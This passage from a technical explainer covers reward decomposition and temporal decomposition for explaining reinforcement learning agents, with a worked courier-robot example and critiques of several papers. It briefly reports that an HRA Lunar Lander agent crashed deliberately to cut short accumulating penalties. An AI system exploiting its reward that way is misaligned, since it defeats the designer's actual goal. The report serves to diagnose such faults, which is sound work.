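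Reward types are also easy to confuse with the events behind them. If the battery runs flat, the robot incurs the 20-point penalty and also loses the delivery. If the battery never ran flat, the direct route's delivery value would be 21.87, not 15.31. The delivery difference of +2.41 therefore combines a gain of 6.56 from avoiding a flat battery with a loss of 4.16 from arriving two steps later. With no risk of a flat battery, the direct route would be worth 18.43 in total and the robot would take it. The robot therefore takes the detour only because the battery could run flat, though it would still do so if a flat battery carried no penalty.

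### What the first experiments found

Juozapaitis and colleagues built an interface for reinforcement learning specialists. A user loads a trained agent and a saved run, steps through the run, and picks two actions at any point to see their RDX and MSX. The researchers used the interface themselves and described what they noticed. Besides the agent that kept hitting a wall in CliffWorld, they report three findings from Lunar Lander, where landing safely earns 100 points and crashing loses 100.

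The agents that landed well seemed to choose their actions almost entirely for the shaping rewards. In a typical state near the landing pad, the researchers compared firing the main engine with doing nothing. They expected the crash penalty to matter most, but the MSX contained the rewards for velocity and for distance to the pad. They saw the same pattern at other decision points and took it as a warning, since a designer ultimately cares about landing, not shaping.

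A less worrying explanation is that each engine burst lasts one time step, and the agent can correct it at the next. A single action therefore has little effect on whether the rocket lands safely, but it immediately changes the shaping rewards. These frequent rewards will tend to dominate a comparison of single actions even if the landing bonus influenced the policy as a whole.

The second finding concerns the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), the training rule that lets each reward type assume its own best next action. The HRA agent crashed on purpose, or flew out of the frame. Just before one crash, the RDX showed that it did nothing, rather than fire the engine, because doing nothing avoided penalties for fuel, speed and instability. A crash ends the episode, and the small penalties end with it. (The courier's figures contain a trace of the same effect, as a flat battery slightly improves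 the movement value by ending the trip early.)

They also noticed that HRA gave large positive values to reward types that can only be negative, such as the velocity penalty. They traced this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the network's parameters, which produced small positive values by accident early in training. The agent then used those values in its training targets, which made the error grow. Nobody could have seen this error in a total that mixes rewards and penalties, because such a total can correctly be positive.

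All three are observations from case studies. Juozapaitis and colleagues don't report how often shaping rewards dominated or how often users would find a fault faster with the interface than without it.

### Compared with what?

The RDX compares an action with an alternative, and its explanation can change with the alternative chosen. Suppose the courier can also wait one step before going to the charger, and that waiting doesn't drain the battery. Waiting is worth 10.73, more than the direct route, so it becomes the second-best action. Compared with waiting, going to the charger at once gains 1.77 from delivery, 0.53 from movement and nothing from the battery. A tool that always compares the best action with the second best would therefore leave the battery out of its explanation for going to the charger.

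A published example shows the same effect. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up cubes and avoid bowls. Each action is a whole grasp at one point in the camera image, because a user is more likely to ask "why that cube?" than "why did the wrist turn?". The shape reward is 1 for a cube and 0 for a bowl, and the colour reward depends on the object's place in the rainbow. In one scene, the arm had these options:

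| Grasp | Colour | Shape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cube, chosen | 0.557 | 0.516 | 1.073 |
| Another spot on a blue cube | 0.577 | 0.426 | 1.003 |
| Red cube | 0.017 | 0.745 | 0.762 |

Lu and colleagues' simple answer to "why this action?" is the reward type that contributes most to the chosen action's value, which for this grasp is colour. Colour also explains why the arm preferred this grasp to the red cube, with a difference of +0.54 against −0.229 for shape. But shape explains why the arm preferred it to the other blue grasp, with a difference of +0.09, while colour counts slightly against the choice, at −0.02.

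Both blue grasps are on cubes, so the difference in their "shape" values can't mean that one target is more cube-shaped than the other. It might reflect how likely each spot is to give a good grip, or it might be an error in the network.

They passed these numbers to ChatGPT so that users could ask questions in plain language. The printed prompt lists the shape differences as −0.09 and −0.279, but its own component values give +0.09 and −0.229. The wrong sign makes the chosen grasp look worse than the other blue grasp on both reward types. ChatGPT's answer about the red cube was still right, because the error in the second difference didn't change its sign. A one-line check that the differences add up to the difference between the totals would have caught both mistakes.

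To choose which alternatives to show, Lu and colleagues sensibly take the action with the highest value for each reward type alone. For the courier, the chart would then include the direct route, which has the best movement value, and comparing it with the chosen route would reveal the battery's role. These values are calculated on the assumption that the robot follows its usual policy afterwards, so the best action for a type isn't necessarily what a robot trained on that type alone would do.

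### Scale

The differences are in units of reward, so multiplying the whole reward function by ten makes every bar ten times longer and changes nothing else. If someone rescales each type separately to make a chart easier to read, the bars no longer add up to the lead, and a small reward can look as important as a large one.

*Explaining Online Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Self-Adaptive Systems* (Feit, Metzger and Pohl, 2022) offers a safer adjustment. For each reward type, it subtracts the lowest value among the available actions from every action's value. With the courier's three options, this gives the charger route 2.41 for delivery, 4.86 for battery and 0.53 for movement, while the direct route gets 0, 0 and 2.00. The charger route's total lead over the direct route is still 5.80, and a bonus that is the same for every action disappears from the chart.

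But the bars now depend on which bad actions the robot could have taken. If the robot can also abandon the parcel, which has a delivery value of 0, the delivery bars jump back to 17.71 and 15.31. Delivery looks like the main concern again, although the two routes haven't changed. Feit and colleagues show both versions of the chart because the adjustment can lose information.

### Following the reasons through an episode

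Repeating the comparison at every step of a recorded run shows when the reward types behind an agent's choices change. At each state, you can compute the component values of the chosen action and the alternative, subtract one set from the other, and plot one line per reward type. It helps to keep the same pair of actions and the same order of subtraction, because if you always subtract the rejected action from the chosen one, every line changes sign whenever the agent switches between them.

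Suppose the courier makes the same trip several times in a day while its battery drains, and only rewards from the current parcel count. The differences below are for the charger route minus the direct route.

| Chance of a flat battery on the direct route | Delivery | Battery | Movement | Total | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −4.16 | 0 | −1.25 | −5.40 | Direct |
| 14% | −1.09 | +2.27 | −1.35 | −0.17 | Direct |
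| 15% | −0.87 | +2.43 | −1.36 | +0.20 | Charger |
| 30% | +2.41 | +4.86 | −1.47 | +5.80 | Charger |

In the morning, the robot goes straight to the customer because that delivers the parcel sooner. By the last trip, the battery is the strongest reason for its choice. The reward function and the policy stay the same all day, and only the state changes.

In each of the two middle rows, the actions are nearly tied. No entry differs by more than 0.22 between these rows, yet the explanation changes from "delivery and movement, despite the battery" to "the battery, despite delivery and movement". Near a tie, almost any reward type contributes more than the lead and so counts as deciding. A small error in a component value could also reverse the choice, as it can during training.

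Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer*, note that researchers often judge explanations of reinforcement learning by their consistency over several steps. A correct explanation would fail that test here. Plotting the lead along with the reasons is better because it shows readers which changes happened when the agent was almost indifferent.

Some tools skip those moments and explain only states where the choice matters. Two common measures of this are the gap between the best and second-best actions and the gap between the best and worst. On the courier's last trip, the gap to the second best is only 2.30, compared with 5.80 to the worst, because the second-best action is just a short wait. The gap to the second best will understate the importance of many decisions in this way, since the runner-up is often a brief delay. The gap to the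 worst may pick out states where one action is absurd and the rest are equally good.

Feit and colleagues instead look for decisions that conflict with one of the reward types. They designed their tool, XRL-DINE, for software that keeps learning while it runs, such as a web application that rents more servers when traffic is heavy. One reward type covers user satisfaction and another covers cost. A developer can't read an explanation of every decision such a system makes, so the tool flags a decision when one reward type's values differ a lot between actions and the system didn't choose the action with the highest value for that type. The developer sets how large the difference must be, then reads the flagged decisions along a timeline. On the courier's last trip, movement is the type that could raise a flag, because its value is highest for the direct route. A flag shows what the agent gave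 up, and the developer has to look at the other bars to see what it gained.

The tool normalises each type's values before it measures how much they differ. This makes types with different units comparable, but the tool can then flag a reward worth hundredths of a point, even though that reward could hardly ever change the decision.

### Influence, for actions on a continuous scale

A robot that sets the force in each joint has no short list of alternatives. For such agents, MacGlashan and colleagues define a measure they call influence. Ideally, it would be the distance between the action of the best policy and the action of the best policy for a reward without type *i*. That would take a new round of training for every type, so they ask instead how the action would shift in one small step of improvement, with and without that type:

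$$I_i(s)=\lambda\left\lVert\nabla_{a}Q(s,a)-\nabla_{a}Q_{\neg i}(s,a)\right\rVert$$

Here $Q_{\neg i}$ is the weighted sum of all the component values except type *i*, λ is the step size, and the gradient ∇ gives the direction in which a small change to the action would raise the value fastest. Since the two totals differ only by type *i*, the formula simplifies to

$$I_i(s)=\lambda\left\lVert w_i\,\nabla_{a}Q_i(s,a)\right\rVert$$

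A reward type's influence is how steeply its value changes around the chosen action. A value that is large but flat, like that of the courier's 50-point bonus, has no influence. Dividing each influence by the sum over all types gives fractions that are easy to plot over an episode. MacGlashan and colleagues used such a plot to find the moments when their walking robot was at risk of falling.

The measure has limits that the RDX doesn't share. It has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a type supports or opposes the chosen action. It is also local. If a car could avoid a crash only by swerving hard, for example, the crash penalty might have little influence on a slight turn of the wheel. If the agent has found the exact peak of the total value, the pulls of all the types cancel out. With only two types, the pulls would then be equal and opposite, so each type would get exactly half the influence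 even if one mattered far more to the choice.

Influence is probably more useful when measured over many states than in one. In Lunar Lander, MacGlashan and colleagues averaged it over ten training runs. The crash penalty had a lot of influence at first and less later, while the landing bonus had little early on. The shaping rewards for position, angle and velocity stayed influential throughout, and the team suggests that the agent may rely on them too much. This agrees with the RDX result for a different kind of agent, although both methods examine one action at a time and so favour frequent rewards.

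### Finding faults in training

MacGlashan and colleagues also give three examples of how component values can help to repair an agent.

The researchers first compared each component value in Lunar Lander with the reward the agent went on to collect. Most matched, but the prediction for the landing bonus went flat near the end of the episode, when it should have kept rising. The simulator waits many steps after touchdown before it gives the bonus. The agent's observations don't change during that time, so it can't tell how long it has been waiting. The researchers added an input that counts the time since the rocket stopped moving. They trained one prediction network with this input and one without it on 2,000 recorded runs, then tested both on the last 25 steps of 200 successful landings. With the input, the typical error fell from 5.61 to 1.05, and the correlation with the true values rose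 from 0.521 to 0.996.

The second fault was another case of the wrong-sign problem. The crash penalty's value can never be above zero, but the agent's predictions of it drifted to either side of zero once it had learned to land. The researchers capped the training target at zero and penalised positive predictions, which made the values easier to interpret but did not improve the landings. The problem was worst when they cut the agent's store of past experience from 1,000,000 steps to 20,000, and their reported results come from that setting.

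In the third case, a walking robot on rough ground often stood still early in training. The penalty for falling had much more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the predicted forward reward was near zero. An untrained robot falls far more often than it walks, so it learns about the penalty first and stops trying to walk. Over ten runs, robots whose penalty weight started at 0.01 and rose to 1 during training made significantly more progress early on than robots with a constant penalty.

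The first and third repairs would have been hard to find from the total value alone. But these are demonstrations on well-known test problems, and MacGlashan and colleagues say their method eventually learns good policies on both problems without any of the repairs. They don't test whether the component values save engineers time.

Aviation has a stronger need for explanations because, as Lemos (2022) points out, pilots and certification bodies have to know how an aircraft's automation reaches its decisions. His master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Flight Control through Reward Decomposition*, argues that learned controllers may never fly without such explanations. He first tested reward decomposition on a version of CliffWorld with six reward types, where decomposed Q-learning and decomposed Sarsa learned the same policy. He then applied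 it to a simulated Cessna Citation 500 business jet, limited to longitudinal motion, which includes pitch but not roll or turns. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (2024) extends the method to cooperating agents that adjust how a telecommunications network compresses extended-reality content.

### Which features of the state matter

A chart for the courier can show that the battery matters without showing whether the robot used the charge level, the distance to the customer or the time of day. In *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe this as the main weakness of splitting by reward type and try to fix it.

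One existing approach uses saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's output. Researchers made a map for each component value of an agent that plays Gopher, an Atari game in which a farmer protects carrots. The farmer earns 0.8 for hitting the gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole. In a state where the agent had just filled a hole, the map for the hole-filling value highlighted the scoreboard. The score changes because the farmer fills a hole, so the network had picked up on an effect of the reward rather than its cause.

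Their method trains a mask for each reward type, which lets through only part of the agent's internal description of the screen. Training pushes the masks in several directions at once:

- What passes through a mask must be enough to predict its reward type.
- Each mask should let through as little as possible.
- Masks for different types should overlap as little as possible.
- The description of the screen should stay the same when irrelevant details change, such as the displayed score.

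They call this version R-Mask. In another version, Q-Mask, the agent has to learn its component values from the masked description.

To test the masks, Lu and colleagues checked how often an agent with only the masked description chose the same action as one with the full description. In Gopher, the R-Masks kept about 11% of the description and preserved 84.6% of the decisions. In Ms. Pac-Man, they kept about 44% and preserved only 65.8%. When the researchers stopped pushing the masks to be small and separate, the Ms. Pac-Man masks kept 93% and preserved 88.2%. Small masks are easier to look at, but in Ms. Pac-Man about a third of the agent's choices depended on something they left out. Lu and colleagues say the method has difficulty with rewards that depend on each other. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, the agent can eat ghosts only after eating an energy pill.

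R-Mask also answers a narrower question than the one in the complaint, because its masks show what predicts the reward at the current step, while the agent chooses actions based on rewards over many future steps. Q-Mask comes closer to answering the right question, but in the Atari games its masks were less distinct and included irrelevant objects. It did better in Monster-Treasure, the small grid game, where the researchers could compare the masks with the known true causes. So Q-Mask has some support in simple tasks, but there is little evidence yet that it works in the tasks where people would most need the help.

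Some recent work explains an action by finding what would have to be different for the agent to act differently, without using reward types. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, do this for a simulated bike-sharing scheme in which an agent moves bikes between five stations. Given a state, their software looks for a similar one in which the agent would have chosen another action. Three of their four methods search through states that the agent could reach. These methods never produced an impossible state, such as a station holding more bikes than it has room for, but they took between 35 and 191 seconds per explanation. The fourth takes under a millisecond after hours of training, but 18% of its explanations were impossible states.

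Splitting rewards by type can be uninformative, as it would be for the bike scheme. Its reward function subtracts 100 for each unit of shortage and 0.01 for each bike moved, and the agent can move at most ten bikes at a time. One step's transfers therefore subtract at most 0.1, so a chart with these two types would show "shortage" as the reason for nearly every decision. If the shortage penalty is a sum over the stations, splitting it by station would be more useful, because it would show which station's shortage the action was chosen to prevent.

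## Splitting value by future time step

The component values show that the courier robot's detour to the charger is worthwhile because of the battery and delivery rewards, but they don't show that the expected rewards are all negative for the first five steps of the trip. A split by future time step lists the reward expected at each step after the action.

### From one number to a table

The Q-value splits by step because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even when the terms depend on each other:

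$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{h}r_h\right]=\sum_{h=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{h}\,\mathbb{E}[r_h]=\sum_{h=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{h}R_h^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Every average is for the given state, action and policy, as before. $R_h$ is the expected reward at step *h*, before discounting. $R_0$ is the expected reward for the action itself, and if a run has ended before step *h*, its reward at that step counts as zero. The infinite sum converges as long as rewards are bounded and the discount factor is below 1, or every episode ends within a fixed number of steps.

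Splitting every $R_h$ by reward type as well gives the full table. For the courier:

| Route and reward type | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, delivery | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct, battery | 0 | 0 | −6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct, movement | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct, total | −1 | −1 | −7 | 20.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Charger, delivery | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
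| Charger, battery | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Charger, movement | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Charger, total | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 29 |

The 21 is the expected reward from a 70% chance of earning 30. The last movement entry on the direct route is −0.7 because three runs in ten have ended by then. Multiplying each column by its discount (1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on) and adding the results gives 7.23 and 13.03 again.

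A chart can show these entries before or after discounting. Undiscounted entries show what will happen on average, and discounted ones show how much each step counts towards the choice. On the charger route, the delivery is worth 30 before discounting and 17.71 after, so the chart needs a label to indicate which values it shows.

### Where the table stops

Some agents act for thousands of steps, so an explanation can show only a limited number of them separately. That number is its prediction horizon, and a short horizon can reverse the conclusion. For example, if a tool covers only steps 0 to 4, the charger route adds up to −4.10 and the direct route to 7.23. The direct route looks better by 11.32, although the sum over all steps favours the charger by 5.80.

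| Last step counted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charger's lead so far | 0 | +4.86 | −10.67 | −11.32 | +5.80 |

The lead changes sign twice, so a slightly longer horizon isn't always an improvement.

Ruggeri and colleagues give a bound on what a cut leaves out. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, the part beyond the first *H* steps is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{H}}{1-\gamma}$$

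in size. For larger rewards, multiply by the largest possible reward. The courier's largest is 29 (the delivery minus a movement penalty), so after five steps the bound is about 171. The amount left out is really 17.12. The bound is safe but far too loose to show whether this cut matters. It is better to add one more entry that holds everything after the cut. The chart for the charger would then show −4.10 over five steps and 17.12 "later", and nobody would mistake it for a bad route.

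### The discount factor can reverse the choice

The undiscounted table describes what happens on each route, whatever the discount factor. That makes it easy to re-score the same two routes:

| Discount factor | Direct | Via the charger | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −1.38 | −1.35 | Charger |
| 0.5 | −0.71 | −1.03 | Direct |
| 0.9 | 7.23 | 13.03 | Charger |

At a discount factor of 0.5, the robot would go straight to the customer, because a delivery at step 5 keeps only 3% of its weight and one at step 3 keeps 12.5%. At 0.3, it would switch back to charging first, because both deliveries carry little weight and the possible penalty at step 2 matters more. The direct route has the higher value only for discount factors between about 0.32 and 0.67.

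*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives a cleaner case of the same effect. An agent can go left for an immediate 10, or right for rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. Going right is worth 50γ − 50γ², where γ is the discount factor. In the paper's table, this is more than 10 for discount factors from 0.3 to 0.7, and less than 10 at 0.2 and below or 0.8 and above. An agent in the middle range values the 50 enough to go right and mostly disregards the −50 that follows.

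The discount factor γ can also be read as the agent's probability of surviving each step. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) shows that discounting by γ gives exactly the same values as not discounting in a world where the agent has a probability of 1 − γ of dying at each step. A robot with a discount factor of 0.9 therefore chooses as if every step carried an extra 10% risk of ending the trip. When an explanation includes "the agent prefers earlier rewards", that preference comes from the discount factor, which the designer set.

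### Temporal Reward Decomposition

An ordinary Q-network outputs one number per action. In Temporal Reward Decomposition, Towers and colleagues make it output *N* + 1 numbers instead. The first *N* are the discounted expected rewards at steps 0 to *N* − 1, and the last is the sum of everything later:

$$q(s,a)=\left(R_0,\;\gamma R_1,\;\dots,\;\gamma^{N-1}R_{N-1},\;\sum_{h\ge N}\gamma^{h}R_h\right)$$

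In the drone example, flying down past the coins gives values of 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81 over five time steps, and flying up to the chest gives four zeros and then 3.26. The agent adds up each list to choose its action.

The training target relies on a shift. A reward that is *i* steps away now will be *i* − 1 steps away after the next step. So the target takes the list predicted for the next state, moves every entry one place along, discounts it once more, and puts the reward just received at the front:

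$$y_0=r,\qquad y_i=\gamma\,q_{i-1}(s',a^{+})\;\;(1\le i<N),\qquad y_N=\gamma\left[q_{N-1}(s',a^{+})+q_N(s',a^{+})\right]$$

The two final entries merge because both are now beyond the horizon. As in decomposed-reward Q-learning, every entry uses the next action with the highest total, $a^{+}$, so all the entries describe the same policy.

For the courier with *N* = 3, the correct list one step into the trip to the charger is −1, −0.9, −0.81 and 18.30. The target for the previous step starts with that step's movement penalty of −1, followed by 0.9 × −1 = −0.9 and 0.9 × −0.9 = −0.81. The final entry is 0.9 × (−0.81 + 18.30) = 15.74. The four numbers add up to 13.03.

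Towers and colleagues also tried the simpler approach of training only the sum of the outputs against the ordinary target, but the individual outputs did not settle on the correct split. This is expected, since any set of outputs with the same sum fits that target equally well.

For long episodes, each output can cover a group of *w* steps. The shift then moves *w* steps at a time, and training needs recorded sequences of *w* steps. With groups of two and *N* = 2, the drone's lists become 0.95, 1.76, 0.81 for down and 0, 0, 3.26 for up. The printed loss function needs care in implementation because, read literally, it adds up one reward too many in the first group and leaves out the discounts within that group.

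### What the Atari experiments showed

Towers and colleagues used published Atari agents as teachers and trained new networks, with the longer output, to imitate them. Each student first learned from a million steps of the teacher's recorded play, then from four million steps of its own. An extra term in the loss pulled the student's action choices towards the teacher's.

| Game | Teacher | Retrained agent |
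|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

These scores come from one training run per game with *N* = 25. In wider tests with three runs per setting, neither the number of outputs nor the group size lowered the final score much. Training ran at 248 steps per second, compared with 274 for an ordinary agent.

The method adds little overhead, but it explains the retrained student rather than the original teacher. The students scored between 3% and 13% higher than their teachers, so they must act differently in at least some states. If the original agent is in use, it would be safer to freeze it and train a separate network on the same shifted target, with the frozen agent's next action in place of $a^{+}$.

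They then used the predictions, made for 40 separate future steps, in three ways. One was to plot them. In a frame from Space Invaders, the agent predicted a reward every 8 or 9 steps, with sharp peaks at steps 6 and 15. Its later predictions were more spread out, and the fourth reward covered steps 30 to 40. In Breakout, the rewards came about every 15 steps, roughly as often as the ball can reach the bricks.

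The training procedure clips each reward to between −1 and 1. When the clipped reward is always 0 or 1, its average is also a probability, so a bar of 0.9 means a 90% chance of scoring at that step. Because of the clipping, the chart can't show how big a reward is. In Ms. Pac-Man, 10 points and 5,000 points would both appear as 1.

They also made saliency maps for individual steps. In one frame of Breakout, the prediction for the next step depended mostly on the ball, while the prediction for 40 steps ahead depended more on the bricks. A map for the total Q-value would have mixed the two. This is only one frame, though, and a sensible-looking map is weak evidence about what the network uses.

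The third use was to compare two actions. In Seaquest, a submarine game, they subtracted the expected rewards for firing from those for doing nothing at each future time step. The difference had one positive and one negative spike, then stayed near zero. An agent that doesn't fire now will probably fire a moment later and collect the same reward after a short delay. This delay would not have been visible from the two actions' Q-values alone, because they were nearly equal.

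Towers and colleagues take this to mean that the choice makes no long-term difference, but the chart covers only 40 steps and the agents used a discount factor of 0.99. If an agent could earn the largest possible reward at every step forever, 0.99 to the power 40, or 67% of its value, would lie beyond the chart. The true share depends on how long the game lasts. The network's last output predicts this remaining value, so a chart could include it. Grouping steps in eights would also help, since 40 groups cover 320 steps and leave out at most 4%.

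### Events instead of rewards

Temporal Policy Decomposition, by Ruggeri and colleagues, lets the user choose which outcome to predict. An outcome can be any bounded number that depends on a single step, and the explanation shows its average at each future step. The most useful outcomes are probably events, which count as 1 if they happen and 0 otherwise, so the average is the probability that the event happens at exactly that step.

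In the courier's table, for example, the −6 for the battery at step 2 could equally represent a guaranteed loss of 6. A table of events would instead show a 30% chance of a flat battery at step 2 and a 70% chance of a delivery at step 3.

The expected rewards can still come from the same predictions. If the events cover every possibility, never overlap, and each carries a fixed reward, then

$$R_h(s,a)=\sum_k r_k\,E_{h,k}(s,a)$$

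where $E_{h,k}$ is the probability of event *k* at step *h*. At step 2 of the direct route, the robot either runs flat (−21, with the movement penalty included) or just moves (−1), and 0.3 × −21 + 0.7 × −1 = −7.

Probabilities for separate steps don't show which events occur in the same run. A reader of the courier's chart might think the robot can still deliver at step 3 after its battery runs flat at step 2. Only whole runs, or probabilities of sequences, would rule that out.

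### Learning each horizon from the one before

To learn these predictions, Ruggeri and colleagues use fixed-horizon learning, a method that De Asis and others published in 2020 to make training more stable. Let $Q_h$ be the expected discounted sum over the first *h* rewards, from step 0 to step *h* − 1. (For events, replace the reward by the 0 or 1.) $Q_0$ is zero, and each longer horizon builds on the one before it:

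$$Q_h(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_h(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\,Q_{h-1}(s',a')\right],\qquad a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')$$

Two neighbouring horizons differ by exactly one step, so subtraction recovers it:

$$R_h(s,a)=\frac{Q_{h+1}(s,a)-Q_h(s,a)}{\gamma^{h}}$$

For the charger route, $Q_5$ is −4.10 and $Q_6$ is 13.03. Dividing their difference, 17.12, by $0.9^5$ gives 29. Ruggeri and colleagues' formulas sometimes exclude step *h* from $Q_h$, as here, and sometimes include it, so code that copies them exactly can be off by one step.

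They prove that the estimates converge when stored in a table with an entry for every state-action pair, under the usual conditions that each pair is visited infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable rate. The proof is by induction on the horizon. $Q_1$ is an average of immediate rewards, and once $Q_{h-1}$ has converged, $Q_h$ is an average too. Their experiments used a constant learning rate of 0.1, which the proof doesn't cover.

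The division in the formula can magnify errors. At a discount factor of 0.9, the last step of a 30-step explanation requires dividing by 0.9 to the power 29, or 0.047, so an error of 0.1 in the difference becomes an error of about 2.1. Ruggeri and colleagues avoided this by training their predictors with a discount factor of 1, although the policy had trained with 0.99.

They also argue that nobody can learn the expected outcome at each step directly from exploratory data, so it has to be computed from $Q_h$. This is true of methods that need long recorded runs of the policy, but not of the shifted target in Temporal Reward Decomposition, which needs only one recorded step and then uses the policy's own next action. Subtracting the update for one horizon from the update for the next gives exactly that shifted target. In a table that starts at zero, with one learning rate and the same next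 action for every horizon, the two methods produce identical predictions, and errors at later steps shrink along with the discount. The 21-fold magnification becomes a real danger when separate networks predict the horizons and make unrelated errors.

### A taxi with 10 or 9 units of fuel

Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method on a small grid where a taxi collects a passenger and drives them to a destination. The taxi earns 10 points for picking up the passenger and 20 for dropping them off. Each move loses 1 point and uses 1 unit of fuel, and running out of fuel loses 100 points and ends the episode. One move in ten fails because of traffic but still uses fuel. They trained a policy, then trained one predictor for each of six events, with a horizon of 30 steps. They trained the predictors for five million steps, ten times as many as the policy.

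With 10 units of fuel, the taxi most likely picks up the passenger at step 4 or 5 and drops them off at step 9 or 10. There is a small chance that it refuels, because it turns back to the petrol station if it meets traffic early. With 9 units, the taxi probably refuels between steps 4 and 12, and pickups begin only around step 18. The chart therefore shows that this policy's threshold for deciding to refuel lies between 9 and 10 units.

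The chart also shows a risk at 10 units. Three traffic delays would leave the taxi without fuel at step 10, and the expected reward there is negative. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest that a designer who dislikes this could change the penalty to encourage refuelling.

They compared two first moves in another state. Moving south, which the policy prefers, most likely leads to a pickup at step 2 and a drop-off at step 7, but has about a one-half chance of running out of fuel at step 6. Moving east leads to refuelling first, but the predictions show a comparable risk of running out later and more reward lost to movement and refuelling. A plot of the running difference in expected return made this visible, and by step 29 the difference clearly favoured south.

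Because the grid is small, they could calculate the exact probabilities and measure the errors. They did this for every state that the policy met in 10,000 episodes, and repeated the training ten times. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over those runs, with squared errors in units of 0.0001:

| Event | Mean squared error, chosen action | Mean squared error, other actions | Largest error, chosen action | Largest error, other actions |
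|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop-off | 1.86 ± 0.19 | 1.10 ± 0.03 | 0.12 ± 0.02 | 0.44 ± 0.12 |
| Pickup | 1.03 ± 0.16 | 0.92 ± 0.08 | 0.18 ± 0.02 | 0.21 ± 0.02 |
| Refuel | 0.45 ± 0.03 | 1.60 ± 0.15 | 0.23 ± 0.03 | 0.21 ± 0.02 |
| Failure | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 0.07 ± 0.07 | 0.17 ± 0.03 | 0.34 ± 0.08 |
| Traffic | 2.46 ± 0.07 | 2.42 ± 0.15 | 0.28 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.16 |
| Move | 4.91 ± 0.30 | 5.86 ± 0.43 | 0.28 ± 0.02 | 0.78 ± 0.07 |

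Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the explanations are "reliable and trustworthy". The averages support this conclusion, since even the worst corresponds to a typical error of about 0.02. But events like a drop-off happen at most once per episode, so their true probability is close to zero at most steps, and a prediction of zero would be nearly right at those steps.

For actions that the policy didn't choose, the predicted probability of moving was wrong by up to 0.78, and comparisons between actions depend on those predictions. Errors in the failure column are very small on average, but a failure loses 100 points, so an error of 0.34 in its probability shifts the expected reward at that step by 34 points, more than a pickup and a drop-off together. Someone explaining a single important decision should check that state with rollouts, because a low average error is weak evidence that the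 predictions for that state are accurate.

Most of the errors were underestimates, because the predictions start at zero and any shortfall at shorter horizons carries over to longer ones. The method calculates the probability that the episode has already ended by subtracting the probabilities of the other events from 1, so it overestimates that probability. Ruggeri and colleagues therefore labelled the category "terminated/unknown".

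### Recovering timing from many discount factors

Some agents already learn several Q-values for every action, each with its own discount factor. Fedus and colleagues built one in order to copy a pattern in human and animal choices. Many people would take $1 million today over $1.1 million tomorrow, yet prefer $1.1 million in 366 days to $1 million in 365. No single discount factor allows both. A weight of 1/(1 + *kt*) for a delay of *t* does, and it equals an average over many ordinary discounts:

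$$\int_0^1\gamma^{kt}\,d\gamma=\frac{1}{1+kt}$$

The network has one small output layer per discount factor on top of shared layers, and the agent acts on a weighted sum of the resulting values. This agent beat a strong baseline in 14 of 19 Atari games. However, an agent that learned all the values but acted on just one with ordinary discounting did about as well, so the benefit seems to come from the extra predictions rather than the unusual discounting.

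The values such an agent learns at different discount factors seem to show when it expects rewards. A reward that adds substantially to the value at a discount factor of 0.99 but almost nothing at 0.5 must be far away. *A Local Temporal Difference Code for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Tano, Dayan and Pouget, 2020) shows that the value, as a function of the discount factor, is a known transform of the expected rewards at each step, closely related to the Laplace transform. With infinitely many discount factors, you can invert this transform to recover every $R_h$. For an episode of at most six steps, six different discount factors are enough in principle.

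In practice, tiny errors ruin the inversion. Here are the charger route's expected rewards next to an invented alternative:

| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 29 |
| Invented | −1.01 | −0.5 | −5 | 10.2 | −13.8 | 34.12 |

The second row describes a very different trip, with a large reward at step 3 and a large penalty straight afterwards, but the values of the two rows differ by at most 0.01 at every discount factor from 0 to 1. This is because the differences between the rows are the coefficients of a Chebyshev polynomial, which stays small over a whole interval despite having large coefficients. If the learned Q-values are only accurate to 0.01, which would be very good for a neural network, we can't use them to tell the two trips apart. Adding more discount factors helps only by averaging out random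 noise. The problem gets worse with more steps.

The usual remedy is to prefer answers without large numbers in them. Tano and colleagues choose the rewards *p* that minimise

$$\lVert Fp-y\rVert^{2}+\beta^{2}\lVert p\rVert^{2}$$

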